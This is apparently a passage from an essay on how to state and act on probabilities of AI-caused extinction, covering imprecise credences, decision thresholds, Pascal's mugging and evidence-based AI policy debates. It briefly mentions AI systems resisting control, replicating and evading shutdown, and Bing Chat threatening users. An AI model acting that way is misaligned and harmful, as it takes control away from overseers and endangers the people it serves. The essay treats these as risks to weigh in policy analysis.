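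Extra digits are harder to defend. Alexander cites research showing that when superforecasters say 23% instead of 20%, the extra digit makes them more accurate. In tests on ordinary questions, rounding their answers to the nearest ten percentage points reduced their accuracy, but rounding to the nearest five did not. Nobody has shown that a forecaster can tell a 3% risk of extinction from a 4% one. But rounding to the nearest five points would turn both 2% and 0.0001% into zero and hide most of the disagreement about AI, so one significant figure is a sensible compromise.

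Alexander also gives the example of Samotsvety, the forecasting group that Sempere belongs to. If it estimates a 17% chance that a president will be impeached, an oil trader will do better in the long run by using that number than by picking another. But Samotsvety earned that trust by making many forecasts that people could check. Alexander's own estimate of a 20% chance that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 has no such record behind it, and he agrees that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly. He shows that a number is the clearest way to report a belief, but not that the belief is accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor show that the belief has little support, which would still be true if it were stated in words instead of as a number.

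An estimate of the risk from AI is incomplete without an assumption about how people will respond to the danger. A commenter on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the example of an asteroid. If we were certain to deflect any asteroid that threatened us, the probability of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but we would still need to deflect them. A world without AI safety work is hard even to imagine, since companies need their systems to be controllable in order to sell them. The commenter concludes that probabilities are useless here, but a better solution is to state the condition, as Marcus Williams did when he gave a probability of 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

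### From "we can't know" to "it will be fine"

The economist Tyler Cowen argues in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) that nobody can predict the long-run effects of a radical technology, just as nobody who saw the first printing presses knew what they would lead to. He recommends "radical agnosticism", treating every specific scenario as unlikely and extinction by AI as one distant possibility among many. He concludes that we should "take the plunge" with AI.

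Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. The *safe uncertainty fallacy* is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. We would have no idea what would happen, and nobody would find that reassuring. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders looking for uranium, or the ship might be empty. But listing 99 harmless possibilities like these wouldn't make the chance that the aliens would kill us 1%, because the possibilities aren't equally likely and we could always invent more.

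Cowen is right that each specific scenario is unlikely, but extinction is an outcome many scenarios share, including all of Critch and Tsimerman's. If there are 100 equally likely futures and AI kills everyone in eight of them, the probability of extinction is 8%, even though each future has a probability of only 1%.

Cowen's post on Marginal Revolution also contains better arguments, and he supports work on alignment. He thinks the calm of recent decades will end whatever we do, so we can only choose whether the upheaval comes with AI's benefits. He also warns that destruction is easier to describe than a working future, so people who discuss AI for long enough will talk themselves into pessimism. That is a good reason to distrust vivid stories. But choosing AI requires some estimate of how much danger it adds, and Cowen predicts that the good will "considerably outweigh the bad". He can't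 support that prediction if nobody can foresee the results of AI, and uncertainty isn't a good argument for explosive growth either.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has a similar gap. They give several reasons estimates of AI catastrophe may be too high, including that a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment among safety researchers. They set aside the reasons estimates may be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict others' freedom. But where the burden of proof lies doesn't make the risk any lower. They also write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader asked how they could be confident of that when estimates of the risk are so unreliable.

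The opposite mistake is to treat ignorance as evidence of danger, as Ed did with the Yellowstone supervolcano. titotal finds the same mistake in the argument that someone could misuse asteroid-deflection technology to steer an asteroid into Earth, and that it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below 1 in 10,000 this century. But we know that very few people want to kill billions, that the plot would need dozens or hundreds of them, and that hitting a planet is much harder than missing it.

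Alexander comes close to this mistake when he writes that someone who knows nothing should give any claim a 50% probability, which is the principle of indifference again. But he adds that nobody is in that position with AI, because we all know, for example, that most technologies don't destroy the world.

Alexander put the risk of extinction at 33% in his reply to Cowen and at 20% about a year later. Only the later figure had a deadline, 2100, which may explain part of the fall. Because he gave numbers, readers can see that his odds roughly halved and ask him why.

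### A range instead of a number

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary, so many philosophers would prefer an *imprecise credence*, a range such as 10% to 80%.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares an imprecise credence to a committee whose members each hold a precise probability. When evidence arrives, every member applies Bayes' rule. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise a range of 0.25% to 12% to about 0.5% to 21%. A range of 0% to 100% would stay the same because no likelihood ratio can move either end, so someone who expresses complete ignorance this way can never learn from evidence.

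The philosopher James Joyce argues that ranges of probabilities, unlike single numbers, preserve the distinction between the *balance* of evidence, which is how far it favours one side, and its *weight*, which is how much of it there is. If a coin has landed heads in about half of 100 tosses, a lot of evidence supports giving heads 50%. If nobody has ever tossed the coin and it may be biased, the only reason to say 50% is that there is no reason to favour either side. With imprecise credences, a person can give the tested coin exactly 50% and the untested one a range of 0% to 100%. But a wide range doesn't always mean there is little evidence. Two equally reliable witnesses might disagree about which way a coin is biased, which could keep the range wide.

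Precise estimates can also lead to a range. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that AI systems will resist control and a 30% chance that governments will respond badly, but has no idea how the two are connected. The chance of both could be anywhere from zero to 30%. Multiplying the probabilities gives 12%, but that assumes the two events are independent, which was the mistake in the example of the six safeguards.

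Elga's objection is that nobody can explain how to act on a range. He describes two bets, which someone who cares only about money will be offered in quick succession. Suppose they are about rain:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't, so it is worth taking if the chance of rain is below 60%.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't, so it is worth taking if the chance of rain is above 40%.

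Suppose someone is offered two bets. The first pays $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, and the second pays $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Someone whose credence in rain is 10% to 80% seems free to refuse each bet, because some probabilities in that range make it a bad one. But refusing both means giving up a certain $5. Someone with a single probability would take at least one, because the first bet is favorable at any probability below 60% and the second at any probability above 40%.

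An official could make the same mistake about AI. Suppose the official puts the risk of a major AI accident at 1% to 12%. A defence programme would cost $2 billion and save $100 billion if the accident happens, so it is worthwhile if the risk is above 2%. A plan to introduce AI more quickly would gain $5 billion if there is no accident and lose $95 billion if there is one, so it is worthwhile if the risk is below 5%. Because the official's range extends below 2% and above 5%, rejecting both seems permissible, but adopting both would gain $3 billion whether or not there is an accident.

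Elga considers several rules that would prevent this and rejects them all. The bettor could use the midpoint of the range, 45%, but then a ticket that pays $100 if it rains would have to be worth exactly $45 to them. If the evidence is too vague to support a belief of exactly 45%, it is also too vague to support that price. Another rule would narrow the range after each choice, but then putting on a raincoat would make people more confident of rain. The bettor could also plan to take Bet B after refusing Bet A. But the refused bet no longer affects what they can win, so Elga sees no reason why it should change their decision.

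Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also thinks Elga doesn't prove his case. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend the rule of choosing whichever option has the best expected result under the least favourable probability in the range. The bettor will refuse both bets if they apply this rule to each separately, but will accept if they apply it to the pair, since the pair wins $5 at any probability. This works if they know which decisions are coming, as Elga's bettor does.

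Elga's argument allows two people with the same evidence to hold different precise credences. Someone who accepts it can therefore use 3% to make decisions and still publish a range to show which other estimates they consider reasonable.

Ranges also make forecasters less accountable. A forecaster who says "between 0.1% and 60%" is very hard to prove wrong. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) uses a proof that imprecise probabilities have no strictly proper scoring rule, so no way of scoring ranges always gives people a reason to state the range they really believe.

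### How easily the number would move

*Resilience* is how well a credence withstands new evidence. Suppose one person has seen a coin land heads in 50 of 100 tosses, and another has a coin that nobody has tossed. Both put the probability of heads at 50%. If each then sees ten heads in a row, Laplace's rule raises the first person's credence to about 54% and the second's to about 92%. The coins were equally good for a single bet on the next toss, but anyone who could watch a few tosses before betting would learn far more from the untossed coin.

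Many people prefer known odds even for a single bet, and resilience doesn't justify that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example by Daniel Ellsberg, in which an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". The first preference makes sense only if red is more likely than blue, and the second only if blue is more likely than red, so no single set of probabilities fits both. Supporters of imprecise credences can treat the dislike of unknown odds as rational. Others think people dislike unknown odds because they suspect that whoever offers such a bet has an advantage.

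How much an estimate of AI catastrophe would change depends on which new evidence we have in mind. Learning the aims of a superintelligent system might change it enormously, but Irving expects decisive evidence to come too late. In the 2023 study of sceptical and concerned forecasters, even the best crux was expected to narrow the gap between the two groups very little by 2030. An estimate can therefore rest on very little evidence and still be unlikely to change much in the next few years.

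### The same estimate in five forms

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser distinguish a probability from the confidence people should have in it. They assess confidence by the quality of the evidence, the spread of reasonable opinion, and how much new information is likely to change the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasts of AI catastrophe rest on weak evidence and that reasonable opinions about the probability vary widely.

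These features don't always occur together. An election forecast made a year before the vote may use good polls, and most analysts may agree with it, but everyone expects it to change. Estimates of the chance of extinction by AI are based on weak evidence and differ widely from person to person, but they may change less in the next year than the election forecast does.

Suppose someone puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction before 2100 at 3%, the median among the tournament's AI experts. They could report it in any of these forms:

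| Form | The estimate | What a reader learns | What a reader can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | "Unlikely, but a real possibility" | The person takes the risk seriously | Whether they mean 10% or 0.01% |
| One number | 3% | How the person weighs extinction against survival | How much evidence they have |
| Imprecise credence | 0.25% to 12% | Which probabilities they think the evidence allows | Which number, if any, they would use to make a decision |
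| Number with resilience | 3%, probably falling to 1% after two more years of evidence, but possibly rising to 7% | How much they expect to learn, and how soon | Why they chose 3%, and how many people disagree |
| Number with Friedman and Zeckhauser's distinctions | 3%, from arguments and tests of weaker systems; half of the AI experts gave 0.25% to 12%; two more years of evidence will probably lower it to 1% but could raise it to 7% | How good the evidence is, how much experts disagree, and how far the estimate may move | Which arguments persuaded them |

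The 1% and 7% are invented, but they satisfy the averaging rule if the person thinks a fall to 1% is twice as likely as a rise to 7%. The range of 0.25% to 12% covers only the middle half of the AI experts' answers. As an imprecise credence, this range describes one person's uncertainty, but in the last row it describes disagreement between people who may each have had a precise number in mind.

Hubinger's ">10% within the next decade" shows that he considers the danger serious and near, but he might mean 11% or 60%. Readers would learn more if he added his best single estimate and one result that would bring it below 10%.

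## How much confidence is needed before acting

People can have good reason to act on a claim they think is probably false. A homeowner who sees a 1-in-300 chance of a fire this year expects the house to survive and still buys insurance. But someone who is 90% sure of a disaster has no reason to take a precaution that wouldn't help. To decide whether to act, we need to know how likely the outcome is, what is at stake, what we would give up to take a precaution, and how well it would work.

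A cautious forecast can also be the wrong basis for a cautious decision. In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the example of a toll bridge. A cautious accountant would assume that half the expected number of drivers will cross, while a cautious engineer would assume ten times the expected number, most of them in heavy lorries.

### A simple threshold

Suppose a catastrophe has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*. A precaution costs *C* and removes a fraction *r* of the risk. Without the precaution, the expected loss is pL. With it, people pay C and still face an expected loss of (1 − r)pL. The precaution is worth taking if rpL is greater than C, or:

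p > C / (rL)

Take a $100 billion programme that would remove a tenth of the risk of human extinction. If we count only the 8 billion people alive today and value each life at $1 million, the loss is $8,000 trillion. The threshold is then:

$100 billion ÷ (0.1 × $8,000 trillion) = 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000

The superforecasters' 0.38% is 30 times this threshold, and the AI experts' 3% is 240 times it. David Thorstad's 0.00002% is far below it and would justify spending at most $160 million on the same programme.

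The threshold depends on whose lives we count. If a country of 340 million people paid the full cost and counted only its own citizens, the threshold would be a probability of about 0.3%, just below the superforecasters' estimate. A higher value for each life would lower the threshold in proportion.

### Precautions that may fail or backfire

The fraction *r* is often harder to estimate than the probability of catastrophe. These are the thresholds for the same $100 billion:

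| Share of the risk removed | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0125% |
| 1% | 0.125% |
| 0.1% | 1.25% |
| 0.01% | 12.5% |

If we don't know *r*, we should usually use the mean of its possible values. If a programme is equally likely to remove 10% of the risk or none of it, the mean is 5%, which only doubles the threshold to 0.025%. But if it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of removing 10% and otherwise removes none, the threshold is 12.5%. Two people who both put the risk at 3% can therefore disagree about whether to fund the programme because they disagree about how likely it is to work.

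Using the mean can mislead if precautions work best where they are least needed. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy to control, with a risk of 1%, or hard to control, with a risk of 19%. The programme removes a tenth of the risk in the easy case and none in the hard one. Multiplying the average risk of 10% by the average *r* of 5% gives a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, but the expected reduction is actually 0.05 percentage points.

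A precaution can also create risks of its own. If it has a probability *s* of causing a catastrophe, the condition becomes:

p > C / (rL) + s / r

If the $100 billion programme has a 1-in-10,000 chance of backfiring, the threshold rises ninefold, to about 0.11%. If the chance is 1 in 200, the threshold rises to 5%. Safety research could backfire by making AI more useful and so speeding up its development, and restrictions could backfire by giving less careful developers the lead.

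Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect restrictions to increase the risk, also wrote the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. According to oliviahelens's summary in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they argue in that paper that drastic measures designed for a superintelligence people can hardly control would backfire if AI proves to be an ordinary technology. This is a good reason to estimate *s*, but it doesn't show that *s* is large.

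The formula can also be applied to Geoffrey Irving's call for a pause in AI development. A pause would cost much more than $100 billion because it would delay AI's benefits. Suppose a year's pause would cost $2 trillion in ordinary output and had a 10% chance of delaying a boom worth another $30 trillion. The expected cost would be $5 trillion. If the pause removed a tenth of the risk, it would be worthwhile at any probability above about 0.6%.

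At Irving's estimate of 50%, the pause would need to remove only about 0.1% of the risk to be worthwhile. It would need to remove 2% at the AI experts' estimate of 3%, and 16% at the superforecasters' 0.38%. But if the pause removed a tenth of the risk and also had a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, it would be worthwhile only at estimates above 5.6%, so Irving would still have reason to support it but someone at 3% would not.

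### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

In the seventeenth century Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist, because the possible reward is infinite. An infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it outweighs any finite gain or loss.

*Pascal's mugging*, a puzzle that Yudkowsky introduced in 2007, replaces the infinite reward with a very large one. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to save a trillion lives in return. If you give this a one-in-a-billion chance of being true, handing over the wallet saves an expected thousand lives. If you are more doubtful, the stranger can promise to save more people. You can avoid this by lowering your credence at least as fast as the promises grow, but it is hard to state a general rule for that.

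In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning in parts of the AI safety community. Some people count extinction as the loss of every human life that might ever exist, which makes preventing it everyone's top priority at almost any probability. If we value 10 quadrillion future lives at $1 million each, the probability needed to justify the $100 billion programme falls to one in ten billion.

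The charge of Pascalian reasoning is fair when the risk is one in ten billion. Nobody can tell a risk that small from zero, or show that the programme is more likely to prevent extinction than to cause it. Some researchers who think disaster is very likely also reject this reasoning, and say AI shouldn't get major attention if extinction is very unlikely.

The charge of Pascal's mugging fails against estimates of several per cent. At 3%, the programme passes easily even if we count only people alive today, and it would still pass if we divided the estimate by ten to allow for exaggeration. Homeowners routinely and sensibly insure against smaller risks. Estimates between one in 10,000 and one in a million are harder to classify. It can be sensible to guard against risks that small, as with asteroids, but the case depends heavily on good evidence for the number.

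The case for funding the programme depends on whether the whole project has a reasonable chance of helping, even if each donor's share of the benefit is tiny. If the programme cuts a 3% risk by a tenth, the share of someone who gives $1,000 is a reduction of only 3 in 100 billion, and they might feel they have been talked into paying for a negligible chance of helping. But a taxpayer's share of a flood barrier is just as small, and the barrier may still be worth building.

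### Why the quality of the evidence matters

Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this arithmetic. They write that if we took even a 1% risk to billions of lives seriously, governments should increase spending by orders of magnitude and consider stopping AI development. But they object that no sound method supports the 1% estimate.

For a single decision that can't wait, the formula needs only a probability, as long as that probability already accounts for how weak the evidence is. The driver who had to cross a bridge that might be cracked faced such a decision. But we shouldn't always believe the estimate we hear. Suppose someone examines 100 speculative dangers, each with a true risk of 0.1%, and estimates 90 of the risks correctly but the other ten at ten times their true value. If they fund precautions against the ten dangers with the highest estimates, they will pick exactly the ten they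 overestimated.

Weak evidence can also be a reason to do research first. In the example of the $5 trillion pause, suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 3%. Pausing now has an expected net benefit of $7.4 trillion. If cheap research could soon show which figure is right, waiting would be better, because we would pause only if the risk were 3%, for an expected net benefit of $9.5 trillion. But if the delay halved the share of the risk that a pause could remove, the expected net benefit of waiting would be only $3.5 trillion. Anyone who expects decisive evidence to arrive too late, as Irving does, therefore has a reason to act before the research is finished.

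### Who owes the justification

Narayanan and Kapoor think a government that acts on a forecast has to explain the reasons for it, because a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For example, a rule against releasing AI models for anyone to download would hurt the people and companies that benefit from downloadable models. The government would have to convince them that a speculative future danger justified doing so.

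This is why they put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, who must defend their figures against the charge that they are too high. They would scrutinize low estimates just as closely if anyone used those to justify restrictions. They don't object to companies and other private decision-makers using forecasts.

The philosopher Richard Chappell thinks people who dismiss the danger have something to justify too. His "basic argument" runs as follows:

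1. Humanity will eventually develop superintelligence, since nothing in principle prevents it.
2. We can't be confident that it is more than a decade away, and should give it at least a 1% chance of arriving within five years.
3. We can't be confident that humanity would long survive its arrival. Even if progress is gradual, people could still lose control step by step.
4. We shouldn't neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment.
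5. AI therefore warrants urgent research and precautions.

Chappell asks those who disagree to say which premise they reject. His 1% is only the chance that superintelligence arrives, so the risk of extinction also depends on how likely it is to kill everyone once it does. If that likelihood is 10%, the combined risk is 0.1%, eight times the threshold for the $100 billion programme. If it is 1%, the combined risk is 0.01%, just below the threshold. The argument therefore depends on a substantial chance of disaster in step 3, and "we can't be confident" doesn't give a figure for that chance.

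One AI researcher who replied to Chappell rejected the second premise. He thought superintelligence had far less than a 1% chance of arriving in any given decade and that existing language models were not a step towards it. He argued that AI risk already gets plenty of attention, and that nobody can usefully study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist. Another critic put the chance of human extinction in the next ten years at one in ten million, which would justify spending only $80 million on the programme.

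Chappell answered that superintelligence is much more likely to arrive in a decade when progress is surprising and some experts take the possibility seriously than in a typical decade. He also stressed that saying something has a credible chance of happening is a much weaker claim than predicting it. His reply is strong against anyone who bases their estimate on the average decade, especially after the results of 2026. It doesn't address the objection that safety research may achieve little, which is about *r* rather than *p*.

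Chappell disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor less about policy than it may seem. Chappell leaves open which precautions to take, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't want governments to do nothing. Their arguments conflict mainly over who must justify themselves by default. Narayanan and Kapoor start from the freedom of people who build and use AI, but everyone else is exposed to any danger AI creates, usually without having agreed to it, and can demand a justification too. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that anyone could then block anything by imagining a disaster, and they note that governments don't spend much time worrying about alien invasions.

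A sensible compromise is to demand more evidence for measures that place greater burdens on people or are harder to undo. A credible explanation of how AI could cause harm may be enough to justify requiring companies to report accidents, but a long ban on AI development requires a much stronger case. An official who believes the risk is 10% still has to give the public reasons it can examine.

### The debate over evidence-based policy

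The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The previous edition warned that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary". The 2026 edition adds the risk that ineffective measures will be hard to remove, which is a reason to give early rules an expiry date.

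Some people demand strong evidence before acting. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill and said the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". The same year Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that evidence of a risk should meet a high standard before governments make major policy commitments.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard can stop governments from getting the evidence they need. They distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from *process* rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, for example, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, and requiring nutrition facts on the label is a process rule. They accept that limited evidence can be a reason to delay substantive rules, but they see it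 as a reason to adopt process rules now.

They give several reasons not to rely only on existing evidence. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. A good safety record can also mislead, as the space shuttle Challenger's nine successful launches did before it broke apart in 1986.

Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, including registration of the most advanced systems, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them by February 2025 and the United Kingdom one. They answer the objection that such rules would lead to stricter ones by saying this would happen only if policymakers found the resulting information persuasive. That is a fair answer if governments respond well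 to evidence, but it may not reassure a company that expects them to overreact. They are also too quick to call the cost of mistaken registration practically negligible. Extra paperwork costs one large company little, but a poorly drafted rule could affect many small ones.

The two sides soon moved closer together. After his veto, Newsom requested *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in which Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote that evidence should include historical comparisons, simulations and deliberate attempts to make systems fail, as well as observed harm. They pointed out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode. But that prediction rests on well-tested physics, and we have no equally good theory of how advanced AI will behave. The report also recommended several measures from the other side's list, including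 whistleblower protection and reports of harm after release.

By August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers from around the world, had also asked for more transparency and for developer reporting that generates evidence.

### What people with different credences can accept

Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that are "compatible with a range of possible estimates" and helpful even if the risk is negligible. In terms of the formula, a precaution may have ordinary benefits *B*, such as preventing fraud or making hospitals' computers more secure. It is then worth taking if:

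p > (C − B) / (rL)

If B is greater than C, the precaution is worth taking at any probability, provided it doesn't add to the risk. The costs and effects below are invented, but they show how much the threshold can vary:

| Measure | Cost after ordinary benefits | Share of the risk removed | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better software security | Below zero | 0.5% | Any probability |
| Incident reports and whistleblower protection | $1 billion | 0.1% | 0.0125% |
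| Research on controlling AI | $20 billion | 1% | 0.025% |
| A one-year pause | $5 trillion | 10% | 0.6% |
| A twenty-year ban | $200 trillion | 50% | 5% |

Someone who puts the risk at 0.38% and someone who puts it at 20% can agree on the measures in the first three rows, but they will still disagree about whether those measures are enough. One reader told Narayanan and Kapoor that policies should also help on balance if the risk is high. A set of measures chosen only because sceptics accept them might not meet that standard.

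In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) favour a broad range of defences, of which alignment is only one. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely on making every model safe or keeping models from people who would misuse them. They accept that slowing change can buy time, but oppose preserving the status quo for its own sake, as when people resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

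Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, describe a similar approach for risks whose probability nobody can estimate reliably. Governments would reduce weaknesses in society, limit how far harm can spread and stay able to adapt. For example, we may know that AI can help with some cyberattacks without knowing how much more damage attackers will do across the economy. Stronger defences help whether the increase is large or small.

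Resilience protects well against accidents and attacks that people survive. It helps much less against the sudden takeover that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, in which nobody is left to recover. Someone who thinks most of the danger comes from such a takeover should therefore give resilience a low *r*, even if they support it for other reasons.

The same approach can apply to claims of extreme benefit. Google DeepMind's *Economic Policy for AGI* compares 24 labour, welfare and tax policies in futures ranging from mild disruption to an economy that no longer needs human labour. It recommends a phased "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax, which pays people whose income falls below a set level. Phasing matters because a generous version would be expensive if the disruption turned out to be mild.

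People can also agree in advance on stronger measures that take effect only if specified evidence appears. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the median sceptic put the risk at about 0.1%, too low to justify the $5 trillion pause, but would have raised that estimate to 1% if evaluators found AI systems able to replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown. A 1% risk would be enough to justify the pause if the pause removed a tenth of that risk.

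The median sceptic saw only a 1% chance of such a finding by 2030, so promising to pause if it happened would have an expected cost of $50 billion. The concerned group could also accept the promise, but only as a minimum, because their median estimate was 23% even without the finding, and the finding might come too late for a pause to help.
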